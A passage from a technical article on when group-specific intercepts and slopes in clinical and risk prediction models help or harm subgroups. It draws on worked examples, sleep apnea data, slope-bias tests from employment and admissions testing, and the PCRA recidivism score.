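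While the slope stays shared, improving B's predictions makes them worse for at least one other group. A lemma in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) states that if a model minimizes total error within its family, any other member of the family with different group errors is worse for at least one group. Otherwise, the other model would be worse for no group and better for at least one, so its total error would be lower than the minimum. In the example, a developer could count each of B's errors three times. B's 8 errors would then count as 24, more than the 20 errors in A and C, and the slope would turn negative again. B's error would return to 0%, but half the people in A and half in C would get wrong predictions.

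### The size of the group matters in both directions

One might expect the smallest groups to lose most from the added intercepts. Changing the number of people in B, with equal numbers at each value of x, shows otherwise:

| People in B | B's error, generic | B's error, intercept-only | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 50% | +25 points |
| 16 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
| 36 | 0% | 50% | −50 points |
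| 44 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

With 12 people, B is too small to determine the slope even in the generic model. That model has a positive slope and gets 9 of the 12 wrong, so the intercepts help B. With 44 people, B outnumbers A and C together, so the slope is negative in both models and the intercepts help nobody. The intercepts make B worse off only between these sizes, when B is large enough to determine the slope of the generic model but too small to determine it once the other groups have their own cut-offs.

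A positive gain over the generic model is therefore weak evidence that a shared slope suits a small group. When group B has 12 people, it gains 25 points but still has an error of 50%, which its own slope would reduce to zero. A comparison with the generic model doesn't show this problem because that model also performs poorly for B. Comparing the intercept-only model with a group-slope model would show it, if there are enough data to estimate the group's slope.

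### What logistic regression does with the same people

The tables above come from counting errors, but logistic regression minimizes the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each person's true label. On the same 56 people, it gives a slope of about 0.11 without group intercepts and 0.27 with them. Both slopes are positive, so B has the wrong slope in both cases.

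With a threshold of 50%, both models misclassify all 16 people in B, so B's error rate stays the same. But its risk estimates get worse. Everyone in B with x = 1 has the condition, and their predicted risk falls from 46% to 40% when the developer adds the intercepts. As before, the intercepts let A and C pull the slope further in their direction.

### Which groups determine the shared slope

For linear regression there is an exact formula for the slope that all groups end up with. Economists call group intercepts "fixed effects", and Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic (2014), in *Broken or Fixed Effects?*, explain that a regression with fixed effects and one slope averages the groups' own slopes. With a single feature, the average is

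$$b = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,\mathrm{Var}_g(x)\,b_g}{\sum_g n_g\,\mathrm{Var}_g(x)}$$

A group's weight in the shared slope is its size times the variance of x within the group. In the made-up sleep apnea models, the slope of body mass is 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men. If the clinic sees as many women as men and their body mass varies equally, the shared slope is 1.0. If the women's body mass instead has twice the standard deviation of the men's, its variance is four times as large and the shared slope is 1.3. In a logistic regression, this formula for the weights is only approximate, and the weights also depend on how close each group's risks are to 50%.

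Gibbons and colleagues apply the formula to an experiment in which a South African lender offered microloans at randomly chosen interest rates. They estimate how strongly borrowers in three risk categories responded to the rate:

| Risk category | Share of sample | Own slope | Weight in shared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.5% | −32.4 | 4.4% |
| Medium | 9.2% | −9.9 | 5.8% |
| High | 78.3% | −2.7 | 89.8% |

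The shared slope is about −4.4, so the model understates the low-risk borrowers' response by a factor of seven. These borrowers get about a third of the weight in the shared slope that their number alone would give them, because the lender offered them a narrower range of rates than it offered high-risk borrowers. This can easily happen in medical data too, for instance when a hospital admits patients from one group only above a certain body mass.

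The microloan data show how far a shared slope can be from a group's own slope, but Gibbons and colleagues studied the average effect and didn't compare prediction errors by group. They also replicated seven other influential economics papers, and in seven of the eight papers in total they found at least one statistically significant difference in slopes. The papers aren't a random sample, but the result makes it hard to treat equal slopes as a safe default.

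The formula also shows why adding intercepts can change the shared slope so much. The slope then depends only on variation within groups and no longer reflects differences between the groups' averages. *Why Adding Fixed Effects May Increase Bias* (2025) simulates this with two observations per unit, where half the units have a slope of 0.75 and half a slope of −1.25. A regression without unit intercepts recovers the average slope of −0.25, but one with the correct intercepts gives a positive slope of larger magnitude. The simulation uses settings chosen to produce this result, and the opposite case is just as plausible, according to the post. So adding intercepts can move the slope toward or away from what a given group needs.

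Smolyak and colleagues simulated a case with more features, in which the intercept-only model's shared slopes fit the larger group better. The data had 300 people in one group, 100 in the other, and 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. All ten had a slope of 1 in the large group, but three of them had a slope of 3 in the small group. The intercept-only model performed poorly for the small group because a separate intercept cannot correct three slopes that are too flat.

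### Similar failures with other causes

A group can also lose from personalization when no slope differs. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with no features apart from sex and age:

| | People | True label | Generic prediction | One-hot prediction | Errors, generic | Errors, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | negative | negative | positive | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | positive | negative | positive | 25 | 0 |
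| Older women | 25 | positive | negative | positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | negative | negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The generic model has no information to tell people apart, so it predicts "negative" for everyone, because 51 of the 101 people are negative, and makes 50 errors. The one-hot model has a constant c, a weight f for women and a weight y for the young. A perfect model would need a negative score for older men (c < 0) and positive scores for older women (c + f > 0) and young men (c + y > 0). Then f and y must each be larger than −c, so the young women's score, c + f + y, is also larger than −c and therefore positive, which is wrong for them. The one-hot model must misclassify at least one group, and it makes the fewest errors by misclassifying the smallest, the 24 young women.

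Here the two attributes interact with each other, and neither interacts with a feature. Crossed intercepts, as in intersectional encoding, remove all the errors. They would not help the 56 people above, because that example has only one attribute and each group already has its own intercept. A developer who finds a group with a negative gain should try crossed intercepts first, since they add only a few coefficients, and suspect the shared slopes if the loss remains.

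Another problem arises when the developer allows only one of several features into the model. In an example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a model may use either of two yes-or-no features, which could be the results of two competing diagnostic tests. The paper's description and its table disagree about the size of group B and about which group benefits. Recomputing the errors from the counts in the table gives this:

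| | Errors in A (60 people) | Errors in B (75 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model, either test | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Personalized model, test 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Personalized model, test 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The developer chooses test 1, and only B gains. A does no worse than under the generic model, but test 2 would have halved its errors. Group slopes don't solve this problem, because the totals are the same whether or not the two groups share a slope on the chosen test. The developer has to include both tests or use a different test for each group. With both tests in the model, group slopes matter, because A needs a negative weight on test 1 and a positive one on test 2, while B needs the reverse.

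### The sleep apnea model

In the sleep apnea data of Suriyakumar and colleagues, the large gain for women under 30 came with losses for two other groups. These are the training errors of the generic model and of the model with one-hot columns:

| Group | Patients | Generic | Personalized | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | +11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
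| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | +1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | +0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | +2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | +1.0 |

Overall error falls, but error rises for women over 60 and men under 30. These increases are small in absolute terms, about three of the 123 women and one or two of the 49 men. The overall improvement is also small, around ten patients, and roughly half of it comes from the 48 women under 30. The paper reports that the increases also appear in the test data.

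The table doesn't show why these two groups lose. Among patients under 30, women gain and men lose, while among those over 60, men gain and women lose. We would expect this pattern if the difference in risk between women and men changes with age, which one-hot columns can't represent. Crossed intercepts would then be enough. But slopes that differ by age or sex could produce the same pattern. So could the log loss, since logistic regression minimizes that rather than the error rate in the table.

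To find the cause of the two groups' losses, one would fit a model with six crossed intercepts, see whether the losses disappear, and then add group slopes. On held-out patients, separate models made fewer errors overall than a model with crossed intercepts, which hints that slopes matter somewhere in these data but doesn't show that they caused these two losses.

### When no group can lose

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a condition under which every group does at least as well as under the generic model on the training data. It has two parts. The family of models that the developer searches must contain the generic model. And in each group, the trained model must have the lowest error that any member of the family has in that group. (The paper's formal definition of the first part has the generic and the personalized model the wrong way round, but its proof uses the version given here.)

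In every group, the trained model has the lowest error of any model in the family. The generic model belongs to the family, so the trained model's error there is no higher than the generic model's. The family also contains the rules that give one group the predictions meant for another, so no group would do better on the training data with such a swap.

The condition fails for the 56 people. One intercept-only model makes no errors in A and C, and another makes none in B, so the lowest possible number of errors in each group is zero. But no intercept-only model makes zero errors in all three groups, and the trained model makes 8. In general, the condition holds only if the trained model's total number of errors equals the sum of the lowest number of errors possible in each group. A developer can check this by training a model from the same family on each group's data alone and adding up the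 errors.

Separate models always meet the condition, because each one minimizes the error of its own group. A group-slope model meets it if it has an intercept and a full set of slopes for each intersectional group. If the slopes vary by sex and by age band but not by their combination, older women could still end up worse off, for the same reason as the young women in the example without features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When B has only 12 people, the intercept-only model doesn't meet it, but no group does worse. B's error falls from 75% to 50%, and A and C have no errors left.

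The guarantee covers only the loss that training minimizes. A logistic regression with group-specific slopes has the lowest log loss in every group, but not necessarily the lowest error rate. Suriyakumar and colleagues show this with a linear support vector machine, which penalizes cases more the further they lie on the wrong side of its line. In their example, which had separate slopes for two groups, a single outlier in group B pulled B's line away from the position with the fewest errors, so B had more errors than under the generic model.

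More importantly, the guarantee doesn't extend to new patients. The proof compares errors on the training cases, and a model may reach the lowest possible error in a small group by fitting accidents of the sample. In another example from the paper, a group has 60 positive and 65 negative training cases and no features. The generic model predicts "positive" for everyone, because positives are a slight majority in the data as a whole. The personalized model predicts "negative" for this group and makes five fewer errors. In the population, however, 52% of the group are positive; the training sample happened to contain a few more negatives than usual. The personalized model is therefore wrong for 52% of new patients in the group, and the generic model for 48%.

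That group had only a constant to estimate, but in the apnea data, meeting the condition would take about 26 slopes for each of the six groups. The two youngest groups have 48 and 49 patients, fewer than two per coefficient, so a separate model for women under 30 could fit the training cases almost perfectly and still predict badly for new patients in that group.

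## Testing whether slopes differ

A group of 48 patients is too small to estimate 26 slopes of its own reliably, so a developer needs evidence that slopes differ before adding group-specific ones. The standard tests take a few lines of code, but in data sets of ordinary size they miss most real differences. A developer who reads "not significant" as "equal" may keep a shared slope that harms a group.

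### Plot the outcome against the score

The developer uses the generic model to compute a score, the predicted log-odds, for each patient held out of training. Within each group, the developer sorts the patients by score, cuts them into five or ten bins, and plots the observed log-odds of the outcome in each bin against the bin's average score. If the shared weights suit the group, its points lie along the diagonal. If the points run parallel to the diagonal but above or below it, the group needs a new intercept. Points that climb faster or slower than the diagonal suggest different slopes. If every group's points bend in the same way, the model probably needs a curved term rather than group-specific slopes.

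The vertical axis should show log-odds, not percentages. Small groups need few bins. Splitting 48 patients into ten bins would leave about five in each, and a bin without any cases has no finite log-odds.

### Compare three models

The developer then fits the generic, intercept-only and group-slope models to the same patients, with no penalty on the coefficients. The log-likelihood ℓ of a model is its total log loss with the sign reversed. A larger model always fits at least as well, and the likelihood-ratio statistic measures by how much:

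$$LR = 2\,(\ell_{\text{larger}} - \ell_{\text{smaller}})$$

If the extra coefficients are all zero in the population, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra coefficients. With m groups and d features, the group intercepts add m−1 coefficients and the group slopes add another (m−1)d.

The 56 people in three groups from the earlier example show how the comparisons can turn out:

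| Comparison | LR statistic | Degrees of freedom | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic vs intercept-only | 0.3 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Intercept-only vs group-slope | 77.1 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Generic vs group-slope | 77.4 | 4 | 9.49 |

The group slopes fit these 56 people perfectly, so the chi-squared approximation is poor here, but 77 is far above the usual cutoffs. Group intercepts alone barely improve the fit. A developer who adds them first, sees no improvement and stops would conclude that the group attribute is irrelevant, although it determines the direction of the slope. Developers should therefore test for different slopes whatever the test for intercepts shows.

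In the sleep apnea data, testing all 26 slopes across six groups takes 5 × 26 = 130 degrees of freedom. About 265 of the 1,152 patients have apnea, or about two cases per extra coefficient. That is too few to trust the approximation, so a developer with data like these has to test fewer slopes.

### Recalibrate the score within each group

The cheapest way to test fewer slopes is to treat the whole score z as a single feature and fit one small logistic regression per group:

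$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha_g + \beta_g z$$

Here β is the recalibration slope. A value of 1 means that the shared weights fit the group on average. The predictions are too extreme for the group if β is below 1, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and not extreme enough if β is above 1. The developer fixes β at 1 and estimates only the intercept to see whether the model over- or underestimates the group's average risk.

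With one feature, the recalibration slope is the group's own slope divided by the shared one. In the made-up apnea models, rewriting the two groups' lines in terms of the generic score gives 0.25 + 1.5z for women and −0.25 + 0.5z for men:

| Generic prediction | Women's risk | Men's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | 22% |
| 50% | 56% | 44% |
| 73% | 85% | 56% |

A recalibration slope below 1 in every group usually means that the model overfitted its training data, so a developer should compare the groups' slopes with one another as well as with 1.

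With several features, a slope of 1 can hide errors that cancel. For a linear regression with uncorrelated features, the recalibration slope is

$$\beta_g = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,b_{gj}\,V_j}{\sum_j w_j^2\,V_j}$$

where w is the shared weight on feature j, b is the group's own weight and V is the feature's variance. This is an average of the ratios b/w, in which the features that move the score most count most. Suppose the shared weights on two features of equal variance are 1.0 and 1.0, and the right weights for the group are 1.5 and 0.5. Then β is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, though both weights are wrong by half. A patient with values of 1 and −1 has a score of 0, and so does a patient with −1 and 1. With an intercept of zero, the model predicts a risk of 50% for both, when the right figures are 73% and 27%. A logistic regression would give a slope of about 0.93, because the risk that the score misses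 acts like an omitted variable, but few developers would worry about 0.93.

Recalibration is therefore good at finding a group for which the whole score is too steep or too flat. It almost always misses a group that needs more weight on one feature and less on another. Detecting such a group requires product terms or a refit.

### Choose between a new intercept, a new slope and a full refit

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating*, turn these checks into a decision rule. They designed it for hospitals that import a prediction model from elsewhere, but a group can take the place of the new hospital. There are four options: keep the original model, change its intercept (one new parameter), change its intercept and multiply all its weights by one factor (two parameters), or re-estimate everything. For a model with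 p slopes, the procedure has three likelihood-ratio tests, all at the same significance level:

1. Compare the full refit with the original model, with p+1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Compare the full refit with the original plus a new intercept, with p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept.
3. Compare the full refit with the recalibrated model, with p−1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the recalibrated model. Otherwise, adopt the refit.

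The developer moves from each model to a more complicated one only if the refit fits significantly better than the simpler model. Testing in this order also keeps the chance of changing a model that needs no change close to the chosen level. In simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues, that chance was slightly above 5% in small samples and 5% in larger ones.

They applied the procedure to three medical models:

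| | Indolent prostate cancer | Death after brain injury | Serious infection in feverish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients | 278 | 822 | 2,019 |
| Recalibration slope | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Test 1: chi-squared (df) | 326 (8) | 27 (9) | 36 (13) |
| Test 2: chi-squared (df) | 7.3 (7) | 27 (8) | 34 (12) |
| Test 3: chi-squared (df) | not needed | 18 (7) | 33 (11) |
| Choice | new intercept | full refit | full refit |

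In the prostate data, 49% of the new patients had indolent cancer, against 20% of the original ones, so the original predictions were far too low. The refit also changed some weights a lot, for example from −0.05 to −1.74 for one biopsy grade, but the second test gave a p-value of 0.40, so these changes could easily be due to chance. The refit would have been a mistake because its calibration slope, after a correction for overfitting, was 0.86, and only 0.76 when Vergouwe and colleagues refitted on the first 100 patients. If they had only tested each option against the original model, all three would have been significant, and they would have had no reason to avoid the refit.

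The fever model is a real example of errors that cancel. Its recalibration slope was 0.96, close to 1, but all three tests had p-values of 0.001 because the weights of individual features had changed. Refitting the model raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77, so a clearly significant difference in slopes can matter little in practice.

The procedure treats the original weights as fixed numbers from other patients. When the "new population" is a group within the same data, the developer should therefore train the original model on the other groups. Otherwise the weights already lean toward the group and the p-values are inaccurate. For the weights, the procedure offers only a choice between multiplying them all by one common factor and refitting them all. A developer who suspects one particular feature, as Zink and colleagues did with family history, should test that feature's product term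 directly.

### Why real differences go undetected

The power of a test is the probability that it comes out significant when the difference is real. For slope differences it is low, and a short derivation shows why. Let the data contain N patients, a share π of them in the smaller group. Suppose that in both groups the feature has variance V and the outcome has noise variance σ². A slope estimated from n patients has a standard error of σ/√(nV), so the shared slope, which uses everybody, has

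$$SE_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{NV}}$$

The groups' own slopes come from different patients, so their variances add:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi N V} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\pi) N V}} = \frac{SE_{\text{pooled}}}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

With two equal groups, π(1−π) is 0.25 and the difference between the slopes has twice the standard error of the shared slope. One factor of √2 comes from estimating each slope on half the data, and the other from subtracting one noisy estimate from another. With a 10% minority, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 times that of the shared slope.

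For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so the sample needed grows with the square of the ratio of standard error to effect. With two equal groups, the difference in slopes has twice the standard error of the shared slope. If that difference is half as large as the shared slope, its ratio is 2 ÷ ½ = 4 times as large, and detecting it takes 16 times as many patients as detecting the shared slope.

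| Share of smaller group | Standard error of the difference (pooled slope = 1) | Sample needed if the difference equals the shared slope | Sample needed if it is half the shared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4× | 16× |
| 20% | 2.5 | 6× | 25× |
| 10% | 3.3 | 11× | 44× |
| 5% | 4.6 | 21× | 84× |

In logistic regression, 1/(p(1−p)) replaces σ², where p is the risk of the outcome, so detecting a slope or a difference in slopes takes more patients when the outcome is rare. In the apnea data, 23% of patients have the outcome. At that rate, about 177 patients are enough to detect a shared slope of 0.5 per standard deviation of the feature. Detecting a difference of 0.25 between two groups' slopes takes about 2,800 patients if the groups are equal in size, and about 7,900 if one group makes up 10% of the patients.

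With the 1,152 patients in the apnea data, the power to detect the difference of 0.25 is about 43% if the two groups are equal in size, and about 11% if the test compares the 48 women under 30 with everyone else. In the second case, the estimated difference would have to exceed 0.69 to be significant, nearly three times the true value. The test therefore usually misses the difference, and when it does find one, the estimate is far too large.

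A developer should report the confidence interval for a slope difference as well as the p-value. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is evidence that a shared slope is adequate, while an interval from −0.4 to 0.9 is too wide to show whether it is. Even when the test detects a difference, a shared slope can predict better in a small group than the group's own slope.

### Many features and many groups

With 26 features and six groups, a developer could test each of the 130 product terms separately. If no slopes differed, 6 or 7 of the terms would still be significant at the 5% level on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0004 here and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. It also multiplies the sample needed for 80% power by about 2.5, on top of the factors in the table above.

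A single joint test of all 130 terms avoids multiple testing, but if only one slope differs, it needs nearly six times as many patients as a test of that slope alone to reach the same power. The joint test does better when many slopes differ a little.

The best remedy is to test fewer features. A developer can list beforehand the few whose slopes are expected to differ, for example because one group's data are known to be recorded differently, and correct for multiple testing only across those. The recalibration slope is a useful addition because it needs only one coefficient per group, however many features the model has. Any difference found by searching the remaining product terms is a hypothesis to check on new patients.

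### Lessons from employment and admissions tests

Psychologists have run these slope tests on hiring and admissions tests for more than half a century. T. Anne Cleary introduced their approach in 1968 with data from three colleges. It treats a test as biased if the regression line relating scores to later performance differs between groups. Researchers compare the three models above, with job performance or college grades as the outcome. In intercept bias, the lines are parallel, and a common line errs by the same amount at every score. In slope bias, the error depends on the score. If a group's line is flatter than the common line, for example, the common line tends to overrate that group's high scorers and underrate its low scorers.

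After forty years of research, most researchers agreed that slopes rarely differ. Where they found bias, it was in the intercepts and made the common line overpredict minority applicants' performance. In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) argued that both findings could be products of the method. They simulated almost 16 billion samples under 3,185,000 combinations of conditions, including sample size, minority share, the reliability of the test and of the performance ratings, and the true size of the bias.

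Power averaged 56% over all the combinations with a real slope difference, but these included many large differences and favorable conditions. Under conditions typical of mental ability tests, average power was 14% when the slope difference explained 1% of the variance in performance, and 39% when it explained 4%. Reviews of published hiring studies had found typical samples of about 70 to 125 people. Employers also have performance data only for the people they hired, mostly high scorers, which shrinks the variance V in the formula above. Unreliable ratings add noise.

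A large total sample doesn't guarantee a precise comparison of slopes. Aguinis and colleagues reanalyzed a 1999 study of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers that had found no slope difference, and they estimated its power at 10%. Power computed from the observed difference adds little to the p-value, so a confidence interval is more informative. The correlations and standard deviations they quote give slopes of about 0.158 for White workers and 0.123 for Black workers, with a standard error of about 0.036 for the difference. The data are compatible with equal slopes, but also with a slope for Black workers only a third as large as that for White workers. The 18,232 workers give about as precise a comparison of slopes as 2,263 in each group would.

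The argument about intercepts is easy to derive. Suppose performance depends on true ability with the same line, of slope b, in both groups, and that the majority's average ability is higher by Δ. The test measures ability with reliability λ, so the fitted slope within each group is λb. The groups' average performance differs by bΔ, but their average scores account for only λbΔ of that. The regression attributes the rest to the group:

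$$\text{apparent intercept difference} = (1-\lambda)\,b\,\Delta$$

With a reliability of 0.8, a slope of 0.5 and a gap of one standard deviation, the majority's intercept comes out 0.1 higher even though the true lines are the same. For similar values and a 20% minority, Aguinis and colleagues calculated that a test for an intercept difference at the 5% level would be significant 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% of the time with 1,500. These results are false positives if the question is whether the lines for true ability differ. But when predicting from the noisy score, a group intercept still reduces the average error, because the group's average provides information about ability that the score misses.

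The simulation shows that the older studies could not have found most slope differences. It doesn't show that real tests have such differences, since Aguinis and colleagues put them into the simulated data. They give reasons to expect some, such as stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a negative stereotype, which may depress test scores more than job performance. Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied with data on more than 475,000 students, so low power is hardly a concern. After correcting for the statistical problems Aguinis and colleagues raised, they still found only small slope differences when predicting first-year college grades from SAT scores and high school grades. The predictions were somewhat too high for Black and Hispanic students and too low for women. The old consensus held up fairly well for the SAT, but that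 doesn't assure us of the same for a model built on a few hundred people.

### A criminal risk score

*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) applied the same method to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a score from 0 to 18 that US probation officers use to decide whom to supervise most closely after release. Its 15 items cover criminal history, employment and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes. Skeem and Lowenkamp matched Black and White offenders on age, sex and type of offense, which left 16,537 in each group, and followed them for at least a year. During the follow-up, the police arrested 27% of them for some offense and 7% for a violent one. Because almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, they set the significance level at 0.001.

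Adding the product of race and score improved the fit by a chi-squared of 0.28 for violent arrests and 10.64 for any arrest. The study reported no significant slope difference for any arrest because it tested at the 0.001 level, where the critical value is 10.83. The difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level, or even at 1%. It was significant at 0.001 in two of the study's checks, one that allowed for the length of follow-up and one that used all 48,475 eligible offenders without matching.

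The difference in slopes is small. Each point multiplied the odds of any arrest by 1.28 for Black offenders and by about 1.32 for White offenders. The published coefficients give a predicted risk of about 25% for Black and 23% for White offenders at 7 points, and about 66% and 68% at 14 points, so a shared slope does little harm here. The result for violent arrests is consistent with this. Violent arrests are rarer, so the estimate is less precise, and its interval for the ratio between the two groups' odds multipliers (0.96 to 1.06) includes the 1.03 found for any arrest.

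Skeem and Lowenkamp also tested the five parts of the score separately. Substance abuse and social networks predicted any arrest more strongly for White than for Black offenders, with chi-squared values of 31.5 and 17.9. These two parts contribute at most 5 of the 18 points, so the difference nearly disappears in the total. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that being unmarried, one of the social network items, may be more common among Black offenders and so a weaker sign of risk. A total score can therefore pass the slope test even when some of its items should have different weights for different groups.

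The test uses arrest records without correcting for differences in policing, which could distort them. Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore prefer arrests for violent crimes, over which the police have less discretion.

For other group attributes, the errors in the PCRA were mostly in the intercept. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) summarizes a study of 14,310 offenders in which the score predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's risk. In another study, the score was about equally predictive at all ages but overestimated risk for people over 40 and underestimated it for people under 26. Results for one tool don't carry over to another. The Department of Justice found evidence of differential prediction by race and ethnicity in PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool, although PATTERN predicted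 recidivism well in all five groups the Department examined.

### When different effects call for different decisions

A slope difference can be real and precisely estimated without changing what anyone should do. In VanderWeele and Knol's example, a drug cured twice as many extra people with one genotype as with the other, but people with either genotype should get it if it is safe and cheap. Likewise, adding group slopes to a risk score changes a yes-or-no decision only for people whose predicted risk crosses the threshold as a result.

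Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, build their test around this point: differing effects are necessary for personalization to pay, but not sufficient. For it to pay, different people must have different best treatments. Their K-fold Personalization Test, published in July 2026, estimates how much better the best personalized rule does than the best single treatment for everybody:

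$$\psi = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(X, \pi(X))\right] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(X, a)\right]$$

Here r(X, a) is the expected outcome of a person with features X under treatment a, and π is now a rule that assigns a treatment to each person. The test is whether ψ is greater than zero.

A developer who picks the best rule and measures its benefit on the same data will overestimate the benefit, because part of the winning rule's lead is due to luck. Li and Brunskill therefore divide the data into six parts. They use three to choose the rule and the best single treatment, others to model the outcomes and the probability that each person received each treatment, and another to measure the benefit. They measure it by combining the predicted outcomes with a correction from the people who actually received the treatment in question. They then swap the roles of the parts, repeat the whole procedure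 on many random shuffles of the data, and average the results.

| Data | People | Choice | Estimated benefit (± standard error) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, partly synthetic | 10,214 | training or none | $10.10 ± 2.77 a week in wages | yes |
| Chronic depression | 647 | drug, psychotherapy or both | near zero | no |
| Online courses | 199,517 | five behavioral interventions | 0.18 ± 0.26 points of completion | no |
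| Jokes | 48,447 | ten jokes | 0.134 ± 0.021 on a scale of 5 | yes |

In the job training data, Li and Brunskill had altered the wages of 18- and 19-year-olds so that training harmed this group, so their change partly created the benefit that the test found. The shuffling matters because when they split the same data only once, half for choosing and half for measuring, 11% of the random splits missed that benefit. On the depression data, where earlier research had also found nothing to gain, 8% of single splits produced a significant benefit. Chance could mislead a developer who reports the result of a single split in the same way.

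A non-significant result applies only to the kind of rule the developer allowed, so a rule based on other features might still help. The guarantee against false alarms also requires a single treatment to be best on average. Li and Brunskill have no formal guarantee yet for ties, such as a treatment that helps women as much as it harms men, although the case for personalizing would be strongest in such cases.

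## What group slopes can gain and how much data they need

A shared slope may work better even when a developer knows that slopes differ between groups. The difference may barely affect the predictions, or a group may have too few people to estimate its own slopes well. The choice depends on how much separate slopes could improve predictions at best and how much data that improvement requires.

### The largest possible gain

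Wang and colleagues give a measure of the best case, which they call the benefit-of-splitting. It compares the best generic model with the best set of separate models, and judges each by the group that it serves worst:

$$\epsilon_{\text{split}} = \min_{h}\,\max_{s}\,L_s(h)\;-\;\max_{s}\,\min_{h}\,L_s(h)$$

Here L_s(h) is the loss of classifier h in group s, for example the average gap between its predicted probability and the true risk in that group. The term to the left of the minus sign uses one classifier for all groups, while the term to the right uses a separate classifier for each group. With unlimited data, the benefit is never negative.

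The benefit depends on whether the groups differ in the rules linking features to the outcome, and on whether they have similar features. If the rules are the same, one classifier can use the same rule for both groups and there is no benefit. Suppose two groups have the same mix of features, but people with any given features have a risk of 20% in group A and 60% in group B. A generic model has to predict the same risk for both. Its best prediction is 40%, which is wrong by 20 points for each group, while separate models are exactly right. When the groups have the same mix of features, the benefit is half the average difference between their risks.

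Separate models also have no benefit when the groups' feature values do not overlap. If everyone in group A has a body mass index below 30 and everyone in group B has one above 30, a sufficiently flexible generic model can apply A's rule below 30 and B's rule above it. Separate models therefore help most when groups have similar feature values but different rules.

The gain looks smaller when averaged over everybody, because a generic model can follow the majority's rule and make errors only in the minority. Wang and colleagues prove that the overall gain cannot exceed the minority's share times the average difference, among minority members, between the risks under the two groups' rules. In the example with risks of 20% and 60%, if group B makes up 10% of the patients, separate models improve the overall loss by at most 4 points, although a generic model that follows A's rule is wrong by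 40 points for everyone in B.

#### A flexible model can replace group slopes

The benefit also depends on the type of model. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a feature x has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of −μ in group A and μ in group B. People in A have the condition if x is above −μ, and people in B have it if x is below μ. The groups therefore need slopes of opposite sign.

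| Distance from zero, μ | Worst group's error, one cut-off | Worst group's error, interval from −μ to μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.003% |

A generic model with a single cut-off gets at least half of one group wrong, whatever μ is. A generic model that predicts "positive" inside an interval makes almost no errors once the groups are far apart, since few people in A have values above μ and few in B have values below −μ. Separate models make no errors, so the benefit-of-splitting is 50 percentage points for cut-offs and almost nothing for intervals.

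In a logistic regression, adding x² with a negative coefficient is enough to produce an interval of positive predictions. A developer can therefore sometimes get the benefit of group slopes from a curved term, without using the group attribute. This works only where the group can largely be inferred from the feature. If A and B had the same averages, no curve could replace the group slopes.

#### Evidence from 40 data sets

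Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on 40 data sets from OpenML, a public collection, using logistic regressions and decision trees of depth 7. For each data set they measured how often the two groups' best classifiers disagreed and how different the groups' features were. Splitting helped little wherever the classifiers nearly agreed, and it helped a lot in the two data sets where the classifiers clearly differed but the features were similar. Where both the classifiers and the features differed, all the logistic regressions gained appreciably from splitting, but some of the trees gained little, probably because a single tree can fit a different rule to each group.

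These results are weak evidence about typical medical groups. The "group" was the first yes-or-no feature in each data set, which may not resemble sex or race. Each group also had at least 8,000 people, a size Wang and colleagues chose so that a lack of data would not affect the comparison. The experiment shows when different rules are worth having, but not how much data is needed to learn them.

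A developer can still compare the two groups' best models to check how much separate models could help. With ample data, the benefit for a given type of model cannot exceed the average difference between the two models' predictions for the same people. If the women's and men's models differ by 3 points on the average patient, separate models can lower the worst-off group's loss by at most 3 points. With little data, the models differ partly because of noise, so the check overstates the possible benefit.

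### Separate models compared with group intercepts

The benefit-of-splitting takes the generic model as its baseline. A developer who already has group intercepts needs a different comparison, which Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, call the cost of coupling. It compares separate models with models that take the group as an input but share their other weights:

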